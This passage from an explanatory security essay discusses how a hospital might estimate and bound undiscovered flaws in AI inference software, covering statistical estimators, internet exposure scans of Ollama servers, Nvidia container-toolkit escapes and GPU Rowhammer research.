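The two readings have different consequences for the hospital. If maturity leaves fewer flaws, a young inference server that has never been searched intensively should still contain most of its easy-to-find flaws, and the first such search should find many. Stenberg expects this of any project that hasn't yet used AI tools to scan its code. If the record was a poor measure all along, the hospital also has less reason to trust the twenty-year-old database that banks use. That database may still be the safer choice, but its recorded fixes are weaker evidence for this than they would have seemed in 2025.

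A short list of CVEs shouldn't lower the assessor's estimate by much on either reading. The assessor also can't correct an AI tool's list by multiplying it by a number taken from other software, such as the twentyfold rise in Firefox's monthly fixes in April or the ninefold rise in curl's annual total. Multiplying would give an estimate of zero for a tool with no entries, and one that is far too high for a tool that somebody has already searched intensively.

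The kinds of flaw differ too. Many of the new Firefox flaws were memory errors common in C and C++. Python is the main language in 356 of the 688 projects that Dong and colleagues collected, and ordinary Python code rarely has such errors, although the faster libraries it calls may. A search of these projects would probably find more injection flaws and missing permission checks. Fewer of these flaws would need the elaborate memory tricks that make a Firefox flaw hard to exploit, so a smaller number of flaws could still be more dangerous.

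Dong and colleagues offer some direct evidence from AI tools. They tried an AI system on 20 projects, starting from eight published flaws. It reported 31 candidates, and human reviewers judged 24 of them real. Some of the rejected candidates were features meant for authorised users, or depended on an attacker controlling something that only the operator should control, which is similar to Anyscale's defence of Ray. The system also missed variants in several well-known projects, including LangChain and Dify. Because it looked only for variants of eight known flaws, its result is a minimum and doesn't cover other kinds of mistakes.

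Even a successful search may not lengthen the public record quickly. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. curl has a small team, and although Stenberg works on it full time, the reports took up almost all his working days. An AI project with two volunteers could receive more reports in a week than it can check in months. The catalogue might list no new flaws for the project after the search, and the hospital's server would still contain flaws that the finders, and perhaps other people with the same tools, now know about.

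## Estimating flaws that nobody has found

An assessor can learn little about a search from a list of the flaws it found. Searchers sometimes keep better records, such as how many tests they ran, how often each result appeared, and which flaws two teams both found. Statisticians can use such records to estimate what a search missed, and four of their methods are common in software testing. Each method estimates a different quantity, and mistaking one quantity for another causes a lot of confusion.

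### A run of tests with no failures

Suppose the hospital draws 3,000 requests at random from its logs and replays them, and the inference server handles every one correctly. If the server really fails on a share p of such requests, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The assessor asks how large p could be and still give a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the assessor can be 95% confident that the server fails on fewer than one request in 1,000.

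If the server receives 5,000 requests a day, that still allows five failures a day. To show that it fails less than once a year, the hospital would need about 5.5 million tests without a failure. The rule also holds only if the tests are drawn at random from the requests the server will receive, one test doesn't affect the next, the tester notices every failure, and the software stays the same.

Studying rare failures this way takes many tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that can go wrong only on inputs of 50 or more. These make up about 0.57% of real use, so a tester who samples at random needs about 175 tests on average to reach one of them. The paper's tool, DiSE, first tries to prove that the program behaves correctly on whole regions of input, then samples only from the rest. In the example, one proof covers 99.43%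 of real use. On programs whose failures are rare but concentrated in a few regions, DiSE needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same certainty.

But a tester has to know how likely each input is, and the tool can handle only fairly simple arithmetic on whole numbers. Nobody could describe the hospital's free-text requests that way, especially the ones an attacker might send.

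### Behaviours that appear only once

The statistician I. J. Good published a different method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next test will show something no earlier test has shown. If exactly one test showed each of f1 behaviours, and there were n tests, that chance is about

f1/n.

The reason is that if one of the n tests is picked at random, the chance that it showed a behaviour none of the others did is exactly f1/n. One more test should have roughly the same chance of showing a new behaviour. With 10,000 tests and 20 behaviours seen once, the estimate is 0.2%.

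Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to fuzzing. He ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, and counted each path through the code as a behaviour. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, with 95 such paths and 124.8 million inputs, it was less than one in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, but the method could still estimate an upper limit on the chance of one per input, because a first crash would be a new behaviour and so can't be more likely than new behaviour of any kind.

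The same counts also give an estimate of how many behaviours exist in total. If S is the number seen so far and f2 the number seen exactly twice, the total is about

S + f1²/(2 × f2).

After 12 hours, with 4,944 paths found and 70 of them seen twice, the formula gives a total of about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours it gives about 5,200. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the second estimate was already too low, even though it was based on nearly 125 million tests. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) notes that in earlier evaluations such estimates generally tended to be too low.

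One suspected cause is that modern fuzzers adapt during a run. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer tries more inputs like it, so the chance of finding a given error rises during the run, as Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz explain in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). A proposed remedy is to wait until the number of behaviours seen exactly twice equals the number seen exactly once. Böhme's run had not reached that point after a day, when 95 behaviours had appeared once and 42 had appeared twice. In February 2026, Attanayake and colleagues set out a plan to test whether the remedy works.

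The estimate also applies only to the fuzzer that produced it. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the estimate covers only failures the fuzzer's checker can recognise.

The meaning of f1/n changes if the "tests" are people. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, treat each report from a trial user as a draw from the whole user population. The formula then estimates the share of users who will encounter a defect that nobody encountered in the trial. This estimate is conservative only on average, although they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true share in 53% of runs. An assessor who wanted a reliable upper bound would have to add a margin.

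The method also needs a record of every encounter with a flaw, including repeats. The CVE catalogue lists each flaw only once, so f1 equals n and the formula always gives 100%.

### Flaws that two teams both find

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software researchers do the same with two independent searches. If one team finds a flaws, another finds b, and m flaws appear on both lists, Chapman's formula estimates the total as

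(a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

Suppose the hospital hires two teams to examine its gateway, and they find 20 and 15 flaws, with five in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, its 15 flaws imply a total of about 60. The ones added in Chapman's formula correct a bias in this calculation and lower the estimate to 55. They also prevent a division by zero when the teams find no flaws in common.

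| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Found so far | Estimated still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| 1 | 167 | 34 | 133 |
| 0 | 335 | 35 | 300 |

The estimates depend heavily on a few shared findings, and chance alone can change how many there are. If the gateway really had 100 flaws and both teams found theirs at random, they would still share five or more about 15% of the time, and the hospital would get an estimate of 55 or less. If the teams share no findings, the estimate of 335 comes mostly from the 1s added in the formula, and the data support only a minimum. If there were 120 flaws, two random searches of these sizes would share none only about one time in twenty, so a total much below 120 is unlikely, but the data give no upper limit.

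The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Suppose the gateway has 30 easy flaws and 300 hard ones, and both teams can find only the easy ones. Their lists of 20 and 15 would then share about ten flaws, and the formula would give a total of about 30. That estimate would leave out all 300 hard flaws, and the large overlap would make it look especially reliable.

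The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team fuzzes for memory errors while the other reads the code for missing permission checks, they could find every flaw in the gateway with none in common. The hospital would get an estimate of 335 when the real total was 35. Collisions at Pwn2Own are a similarly poor basis for the formula because some contestants were repeating flaws that others had just used on stage.

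### Fitting a curve to discoveries

Reliability growth models use the dates of discoveries. The classic version, which Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published in 1979, assumes that searchers find a constant share of the remaining flaws in each period. The number found by time t is then

N(1 − e^(−bt)),

where N is the number they will eventually find and b is the speed of the search. An analyst fits the curve to the discoveries so far and reads off N. With only two equal periods the answer is simple. If searchers find x flaws in the first and y in the second, N = x²/(x − y). Finding 40 and then 20 gives a total of 80, with 20 still to find. Finding 40 and then 30 gives 160, and if the second period is as productive as the first, the formula gives no finite total at all.

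The formula would have failed badly on curl's 2026 figures. With 18 flaws in the June release and 9 in the September release, it would have given an estimated total of 36, with nine left to find. The October release alone had 22. The releases were not equally spaced, and the fall to nine came largely from the maintainers' break in July. A growth curve should plot flaws against search effort instead of dates, but open-source projects seldom know how many hours outsiders have spent on their code.

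*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts that in 2005 Andy Ozment tried these models on vulnerabilities in a BSD operating system. The models came from ordinary reliability work, where testers usually work for the maker and someone records the hours they spend testing.

### Does thin testing defeat these methods?

There is a strong argument that none of the four methods can help with young AI tools. Hardly anyone has tested these tools. The tests that exist don't resemble attacks, and the code changes so fast that results soon go out of date. People are also getting better at finding flaws, so past discoveries are a poor guide to future ones. Flaws occur in related groups, but the formulas treat each one as a separate event. If all that is right, an estimate from any of the four formulas would be a guess that only looks scientific.

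The argument is mostly right about the total number of flaws, but it goes too far on some other quantities, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

### Too few tests

This is probably the weakest part, at least for automated tests. Böhme's fuzzer ran tens of millions of inputs in half a day, and a hospital could test its own server the same way over a weekend. Experts' time is much scarcer, which matters more for comparing two teams' findings than for the other methods.

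Mature software, such as an old database, has the same problem to a lesser degree than a young inference server. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about 50%. Aircraft designers may need a failure rate below one in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so testing alone can't demonstrate extreme reliability for any software.

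Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers at City University in London later worked on what an assessor can conclude from limited evidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that ordinary requests can never make the server fail, and has no idea how often it would fail otherwise. After n clean tests, the chance that the next request fails is at most the largest value, over all possible failure rates p, of

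p(1 − p)^n / (1 + (1 − p)^n).

That comes to about 0.28/n, or roughly one in 10,000 after 3,000 tests.

An assessor needs some basis for the 50%, and for a new tool the figure may be little better than a guess. But the result is not very sensitive to it. An assessor who could defend only 10% would get a bound of about 1.1/n, which is four times as high. With a thin record, the bound is looser but still useful.

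### Tests that don't resemble attacks

This part is much harder to answer because the bound of 3/n applies to requests drawn at random from normal use, and attackers choose their requests. Suppose one request in a trillion makes the server run a stranger's code. The hospital's doctors will almost certainly never send it, so the failure rate in ordinary use is practically zero. But an attacker who works out what the request is can send it on the first try.

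An older objection applies to all extrapolation from tests. John Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load, while a program may treat two almost identical inputs completely differently. Böhme replies that the newer estimators don't assume smoothness, and that typical programs don't resemble the invented counterexamples, in which a branch of the code almost never runs. This reply is reasonable for ordinary testing but weaker for security, because attackers look for those branches.

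The best argument for the methods is that attackers also have to search, and many use the same public tools as defenders. Suppose a hospital runs a fuzzer until new behaviour appears about once in 1.3 million inputs, as it did after a day in Böhme's example. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer from the same starting files faces similar odds. The hospital then has a rough idea of that attacker's chances, but not of the chances of one who reads the source code, uses a different tool or starts from a flaw in a similar product.

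### Code that changes every week

llama.cpp had about 18 new builds a day in the second half of 2026, so an estimate for one build is out of date by the evening. But most of the code in a new build is the same as in the last one, and the assessor can keep part of the old evidence.

Suppose a share c of the hospital's requests will run through code that has changed. In the worst case, the new server fails on all of those requests and handles the rest as before. After n clean tests of the old version, the new failure rate is then at most about 3/n + c. With 3,000 clean tests and changes that affect 2% of requests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. This assumes that the changed code can't disturb other requests, for instance by corrupting shared memory. The bound is crude, but it shows that retesting the 2% is a better use of the hospital's time than retesting everything. Where tests run automatically,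 the hospital can repeat them all for each version it installs.

Fixing one flaw can expose another, because a program that crashes at one point never reaches the code beyond it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their estimate automatically covers these hidden flaws, since no more users can reach the second flaw than reach the first.

That holds only for the version that users tried. If 30% of users crash at the login page, the method counts all of them under a known defect. Once the maker fixes it, a second defect just behind the login could affect the whole 30%, and the old estimate would not have predicted this. Similarly, Rohlf had to repair crashes in llama.cpp's RPC server before his fuzzer could reach deeper code. An estimate therefore needs redoing after a major fix as well as after a new feature.

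None of this puts an upper limit on the number of flaws in future code. A hospital that updates its software weekly also has to estimate the quality of the maker's future work, which no test of the current version measures.

### Searchers who suddenly get better

The growth curve assumes that searchers find a steady share of the remaining flaws. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose almost twentyfold in April 2026, mainly because of AI models, and a curve fitted to the previous year's data would not have predicted that rise.

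One could object that the discovery of flaws has followed some regular patterns in the past. Two studies in 2017 measured how often a second party finds the same flaw, which matters to governments that keep flaws secret for spying. In one, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research organisation, studied a private collection of flaws that their finders had not disclosed. After 90 days, 0.87% had become known to others, rising to about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years, CyberScoop reported, and a flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly unusual. The researchers would also have missed any second finder who kept quiet, because they could see only flaws that became public.

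Herr and colleagues looked instead at more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and counted those that two different parties had disclosed. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of their paper had higher figures for the two browsers, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's own automated testing had generated.

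The two studies' rates are not directly comparable. RAND studied flaws that skilled finders had kept secret, whereas Herr and colleagues studied flaws that somebody had already reported. Herr and Ablon stressed in a joint talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), that the length of the observation period also matters. More than 60% of the repeat discoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first. Once a maker has fixed a flaw, few people have reason to report it again, so a low rate may mean only that the maker fixed flaws quickly.

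Still, both studies suggest that independent searchers mostly found different flaws. As with the fish in the lake, if other people find only an eighth of the flaws on one searcher's list, they have probably found only about an eighth of all the flaws. That would imply that even heavily tested products have many unknown flaws, which fits what AI searches later found in Firefox.

These rates describe the past, and using them for an AI tool in 2026 would be a mistake. When many searchers use the same few AI models, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. Collisions would become more common, and Chapman's formula would then give a low estimate of the number of flaws left. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was an early hint of how discoveries can cluster. It went unnoticed for about two years, and then two teams found it independently within days of each other.

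The hospital's supplier can partly control for changes in ability by running the same model, with the same instructions and budget, on every release. But a falling number of new flaws would show only that this particular search is running out of flaws it can find.

### Flaws that share a cause

All the usual formulas assume that discoveries are independent in some way, and that assumption suits AI tools poorly because their developers reuse so much code. The clearest example is the unsafe way of reading network messages that turned up in several inference servers. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, traces how it got there.

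Oligo's researchers first noticed the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Some developers had copied whole files with few changes. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had copied code from both projects. Each project that fixed the problem wrote its own repair. Meta and Modular switched to safer data formats, NVIDIA added a check that messages came from a trusted sender, and vLLM moved users to a newer engine.

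An assessor could count this as one flaw or five. Five is right for someone who has to install updates on five servers, but a count closer to one is better for estimating how often developers make mistakes, because most of the copies are not new evidence.

An assessor can supplement one server's thin record by pooling it with those of similar servers, but correlated records provide less evidence than independent ones. A standard correction divides the number of observations, k, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, six inference servers provide as much evidence as 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation for AI tools, but it is clearly not zero.

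Shared flaws also weaken backups. Suppose the hospital keeps a second inference server from another project in case the first has to be shut down, and each has a 10% chance of a critical flaw this year. The chance that both have one would be 1% if the flaws were independent, but could be close to 10% if one project copied the relevant code from the other.

Projects can share a flaw without sharing any code. Dong and colleagues built InfraScope to search for such cases. One AI agent studies a published flaw to work out what the attacker controls, where the data goes and which check is missing. It also sorts another project's files by the job they do. A second agent searches the files that do the same job as the flawed ones, then the code connected to them. A third tries to confirm each suspected flaw, if possible by running a test in an isolated container.

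One case started from a flaw in LlamaFactory, a tool for adapting models, that let a user make the program load a file containing hidden instructions. InfraScope found the same flaw in ms-swift, a similar tool whose developers had built the feature differently but left out the same check. In ms-swift, the user's choice reached the loading step through a separate command, so a search for copied code or for a direct link between the choice and the loading step would have missed the flaw.

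The LlamaFactory flaw helped InfraScope find 12 real flaws in three other projects, half of the 24 it found from its eight starting points. Separately, a known flaw in OpenClaw led to three more in OpenClaw itself, one of them only after the researchers corrected the system's label for part of the code.

This is the best objection to treating dependence purely as an obstacle. One published flaw shows searchers where to look for others, so the records of related projects can inform them about a project that has no record of its own. The search can also be efficient. Starting from the same eight flaws, a general coding agent found 25 real ones, but it processed more than seven times as much text as InfraScope and raised 39 false alarms to InfraScope's 7. Attackers can read the same disclosures. Meta repaired its flaw seven months before vLLM and TensorRT-LLM repaired theirs, and Modular followed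 a month later. The Hacker News lists two severity scores for the original flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, and anyone relying on the lower one would have had less reason to hurry.

Dependence harms some estimates more than others. In fuzzing, it often makes the estimate too high, which is safer than too low. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth test enters an unexplored part of the code and runs through about 1,000 new steps. If every step counts as a behaviour, f1 jumps from 4 to 1,021 and f1/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They correct this by counting the tests that showed something unique instead of the unique steps, which gives 3 out of 100, or 3%. On real programs, the correction cut the typical error to about a fifth.

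The comparison of two teams can't be corrected in a similar way. If both teams start from the same published flaw, their lists will overlap heavily, and the formula will underestimate the total. A hospital that wants to use the formula should at least ask both teams what they had read beforehand.

### What can be bounded

Test results alone can't set an upper limit on the number of unknown flaws. If the software also contained 1,000 flaws that the searchers had almost no chance of finding, the record of their searches would look the same. Any upper limit therefore depends on an assumption about how hard the hidden flaws are to find, and for young software we have little evidence to base that assumption on. For old software, two decades of past searches help, but Firefox shows that they still leave the number uncertain.

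How often the unknown flaws cause trouble in ordinary use is easier to limit, because a flaw that is very hard to trigger by accident adds very little. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield worked out how large the total could be. Suppose a flaw causes failures at a rate λ, and the maker fixes each flaw perfectly the first time it appears. The chance that the flaw is still hidden after t days of use is e^(−λt), so on average it adds λe^(−λt) to the failure rate. That amount is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. For N flaws the worst case is therefore

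N/(et).

With 100 hidden flaws and 200 days of use, the server should fail on average no more than about once every five days. If the assessor's guess of 100 is ten times too low, so is the bound, but that is still much better than having no bound.

Testers can also put an upper bound on the chance that a particular fuzzer's next input will do something new, if they allow for sampling error and have a checker that can recognise new behaviour. Establishing a minimum number of flaws is easier still, since it needs only confirmed findings. A known kind of flaw is easier to rule out than flaws in general, provided the searcher can show how often their method finds it.

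InfraScope shows that this last kind of evidence is useful but modest. Dong and colleagues compared it with two other tools and judged that 69 of the combined candidates were real flaws. InfraScope had found 24 of them, or 35%. Suppose the hospital's assessor gives a 50% chance that the gateway contains one particular variant of a known flaw. If a search has a 35% chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the chance of the flaw to about 39%. The true chance is probably higher, because the 69 don't include flaws that none of the tools noticed. More searching would help. In one project, the researchers raised InfraScope's limit of three rounds, and by the eighth round it had found several of the flaws it had missed, at about three times the cost.

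None of the four methods bounds the chance that a capable attacker will find an unknown flaw in the hospital's gateway this year. That chance depends on who is looking, what tools they have and which similar flaws they already know about, and the defenders' test records contain none of this information. The assessor can still give a judgement as a range, but should not present it as a result of testing.

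## How the hosting environment changes what a flaw can do

The harm an unknown flaw could do also depends on where the software runs, which the hospital can find out without knowing about the flaw. For example, CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama that the security company Cyera disclosed in May 2026, lets anyone who can send requests to an unpatched server obtain pieces of its memory without logging in. Those pieces can contain the operator's instructions to the model, keys to other services, and other users' conversations (NewMaxx, 2026).

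The flaw's severity score is 9.1 wherever the server runs, but the danger varies. On a doctor's laptop with Ollama's default settings, other machines can't reach the server, and its memory holds only one person's conversations. On the hospital's private cluster, an infected office computer might be able to read questions from every doctor who uses the service. On a rented cloud machine, the danger depends on how the hospital has set up the firewall. If the server is on the open internet, anybody can try to exploit the flaw.

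Three properties of the host account for the differences: who can send requests to the software (reach), what the software may do on the machine (privileges), and whose programs and data share the machine (neighbours). Limits on reach were especially useful here, because a closed network would have kept strangers away from the flaw even before operators knew they needed the fix. Ollama's developers released that fix on 25 February, but the release notes didn't mark it as a security update, and the flaw had no CVE number until 28 April. Operators who relied on the CVE catalogue therefore had no reason to install it quickly during those two months.

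### How many servers strangers can reach

Several groups have scanned the internet for AI services. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports results from the company's own scanner. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, takes a total from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint project with Censys, a company that continuously maps the internet. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* explains that Intruder, which sells security scanning, looked only at web addresses whose names suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm".

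Other counts are available only second-hand. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* repeats a count by TrendAI, part of Trend Micro, and NewMaxx repeats an estimate by Cyera. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports a count by Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections and so benefits when people worry about exposed machines.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Total |
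|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder (Marr) | 2026 | Ollama servers at addresses with AI-related names | over 5,200 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers its scanner was finding at the time | 12,000 |
| Shodan (insecurestack) | April 2026 | Ollama servers in the search results | about 25,000 |
| Mysterium VPN (Paganini) | September 2026 | AI endpoints (addresses that accept requests) | 36,769 |
| SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | Hosts seen running Ollama at least once | 175,108 |
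| TrendAI (FoxxeLabs) | September to December 2025 | Servers that hosted Ollama at some point | about 230,000 (over 113,000 confirmed) |
| Cyera (NewMaxx) | May 2026 | Estimated exposed Ollama servers | about 300,000 |

Much of the gap between 25,000 and 175,108 probably arises because SentinelOne and Censys counted hosts over 293 days. They saw 36% of their hosts only once. Another 13%, about 23,000 hosts, produced 76% of the 7.23 million sightings, or roughly 240 per host. That suggests the scanners recorded a permanently reachable server a little less than once a day. If they saw every reachable server about once a day, the 7.23 million sightings work out to around 25,000 reachable servers on an average day, which is close to Shodan's total.

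Changing addresses also inflate counts taken over long periods. Many home internet providers periodically give customers a new address, and a scanner that identifies machines by address would count a home computer whose address changes weekly as about 42 hosts over 293 days. SentinelOne places 56% of the hosts it counted on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. Counting by address can also miss servers, because one address may lead to several.

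Some of the hosts are honeypots, decoys that imitate exposed Ollama servers. They may stay online longer than real servers because their owners want attackers to find them. Scanners can also mistake other programs for Ollama. TrendAI confirmed only about half of its 230,000 servers, so a total that includes unconfirmed servers could easily be twice as high as one that doesn't. Cyera's count of 300,000 is hard to reconcile with the single-day counts unless it covers a long period or includes many unconfirmed servers.

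The number of exposed servers a study finds can depend heavily on where it looks. The academic paper *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed just one exposed Ollama server, but its scans covered devices at the edge of networks, mainly routers and gateways, where few people run language models. The researchers warn against concluding that exposure is negligible on the rest of the IPv6 internet, which uses a newer and much larger set of addresses than IPv4.

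The scans also differ on who runs these servers. LeakIX says they are cloud deployments, not hobbyists' home machines, but the four hosting companies it names account for only 4,097 of its 12,000 servers, or about a third. SentinelOne found 32% of its hosts at the largest cloud companies and another 32% on telecom and home networks. The scans suggest that both hobbyists and organisations leave Ollama open, but none of the totals gives the chance that a particular hospital has done so.

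### Whether a server asks for a login

A server that strangers can reach may still reject their requests. To test this, Intruder's researchers sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model. Of these, 1,652 (about 31%) responded without requiring a login.

This is good evidence about those 1,652 servers, but the other 69% were not necessarily protected. A server may fail to answer because it is overloaded or its model doesn't load. The servers had also already listed their models to a stranger, so at least that part of the service was probably open. The operators in this sample may also be more careful than average, since they had set up a named web address with a security certificate.

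Marr compares the 31% with the 18% that Cisco published in September 2025 and concludes that the problem is growing. But Cisco found its servers through Shodan, while Intruder started from names, so the difference could come from the samples.

Mysterium VPN's figure looks much worse. Only 2% of the 36,769 endpoints it counted had an HTTP authentication gate, which demands credentials before the server answers a web request. This doesn't show that strangers could use the other 98%, because many products send every visitor an ordinary web page that contains a login form. A scan that looked only for HTTP authentication would count these products as unprotected.

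Intruder's results for other products suggest that the maker's choice of default has a large effect:

| Product | Exposed | Without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | over 5,200 | 1,652 | about 31% |
| Langflow (builds agents) | over 300 | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise (builds agents) | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3% |
| Open WebUI (chat page) | over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Open WebUI normally has the first user create an administrator account. Ollama's server has no built-in login, so an operator who wants one has to put another program in front of it. Differences between the two products' users may explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 150.

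Some of the Ollama servers that responded to Intruder's scan seemed to be built for sensitive medical data. The hospital can check whether its own server is exposed much more reliably than any of these scans. Its staff can list the hospital's public addresses, try to reach the server from outside, and repeat the test from an ordinary office computer. They should also repeat it after every change to the network, since changing one setting can expose Ollama to the internet.

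### What the software is allowed to do

An attacker who takes control of a program gets that program's permissions. If a hospital runs its inference server under an account that can read only the model files, the attacker can at first read only those files and whatever passes through the server. If the server runs as the machine's administrator, the same flaw can give the attacker control of the whole machine.

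AI tools often start with more permissions than they need. Intruder's researchers installed several in a lab and found applications that ran as administrator, passwords written into example configurations, and fresh installations that gave any visitor immediate access to a powerful account. An operator who copies such an example grants these privileges without deciding to.

A tool can also gain privileges from the services it connects to. On one open Flowise server, Intruder found a large store of credentials. Flowise hid the passwords from visitors, but a visitor could have told the agent to use tools that relied on them. The server also offered tools for writing files and running code. A strong container around Flowise would not have stopped someone from misusing the accounts the agent needed for its normal work.

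Scans can easily overstate this danger, however. SentinelOne found that 48% of Ollama hosts advertised "tool-calling" and treated this as the ability to run code and use other systems. In Ollama, the label means that a model can generate requests to use tools. A separate program, such as an agent framework, carries out those requests, and it may be on another machine or may not exist. The 48% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of hosts that were connected to tools.

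A flaw can give attackers much more access, even on a server that anyone can already use. Trend Micro makes this point about the Ollama exploit at Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026. Strangers could already send questions to many exposed Ollama servers and tamper with them, but the exploit would also have let them into the underlying host.

### What separates containers on one graphics processor

The shared kernel gives each container its own view of files, programs and network connections, but GPU memory needs separate protection. The GPU driver keeps a page table for each program, which maps the addresses the program uses to physical locations in memory. A program can't read a location that its page table leaves out.

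If several containers take turns on one GPU, they depend heavily on these maps to keep their data apart. Some of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can be split in hardware into up to seven parts, each with its own share of memory and processing units. A virtual machine provides a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own kernel, and the operator can give it a whole GPU. Users of a single inference server are much less isolated from each other, since one program handles all their requests and one user's work can slow down another's.

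A container also needs a way through its isolation to reach the GPU, which Nvidia's Container Toolkit provides. When a container starts, part of the toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights and makes the GPU and the driver's files available inside the container. The toolkit therefore processes container images, which may come from strangers, while it has full control of the machine.

### Three flaws in the Nvidia Container Toolkit

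In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The toolkit checked a file path in the container's image before using it, but a malicious image could change where the path led between those two steps. The container could then reach the host's own files, and an attacker could use that access to take control of the machine. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2, released that September.

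Nvidia's September 2024 fix for CVE-2024-0132 was incomplete. Researchers found a way around it, tracked as CVE-2025-23359, which Nvidia fixed in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. An operator who installed the September update immediately would still have been vulnerable for more than four months, and a scanner that checked only for CVE-2024-0132 would have reported the machine as safe the whole time.

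Wiz demonstrated another escape at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025. A helper program that ran with high privileges on the host accepted settings from the container's image, and an attacker could use them to make the helper load malicious code. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was also rated 9.0, and Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8 in July 2025. Trend Micro reports that two of three attempts on the toolkit succeeded at the 2026 contest.

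The danger of all three numbered flaws depends on who chooses the images. A cloud company that runs customers' containers on shared machines has to assume that some customer will bring a malicious image, and an escape could expose everyone else on the machine. A hospital that runs one container, built by its own staff, has no hostile customers, but it could still install a poisoned image from a public store, or an attacker could get into its container environment through another flaw.

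One of the world's largest companies maintains the toolkit, so it isn't an obscure experiment. The repeated escapes show that an operator can't assume only exotic attacks can break out of a container with GPU access. Contestants and Wiz searched the toolkit unusually hard, so the escapes aren't evidence that it has more flaws than other isolation software.

### Corrupting a GPU's memory

Rowhammer attacks can cross the barrier between programs even when the software has no coding error. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in tightly packed rows. If a program reads some rows very rapidly, charge can leak from cells in neighboring rows, and a 1 may become a 0 or the reverse. The program can therefore change data it has no permission to modify.

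Researchers have known about this effect in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it in the memory of an Nvidia workstation GPU, the RTX A6000, and used it to make AI models less accurate. In 2026, several teams went further by changing bits in the GPU's page tables, which map the memory each program can use. The right change lets a program read and write memory belonging to others. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes using this access to steal data, tamper with code and take over the host.

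In July 2025, Nvidia advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware repair one wrong bit in each small block of memory and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error elsewhere in the block, in which case the hardware changes a correct bit and continues running.

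The early attacks changed too few bits to defeat ECC. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to hammer memory rows much more intensely. Without ECC, they changed about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, about 7,000 times the 16 per gigabyte in the GPUHammer experiments on the same model. They also report an increase of 23,500 times, but that compares an A5000 with GPUHammer's A6000.

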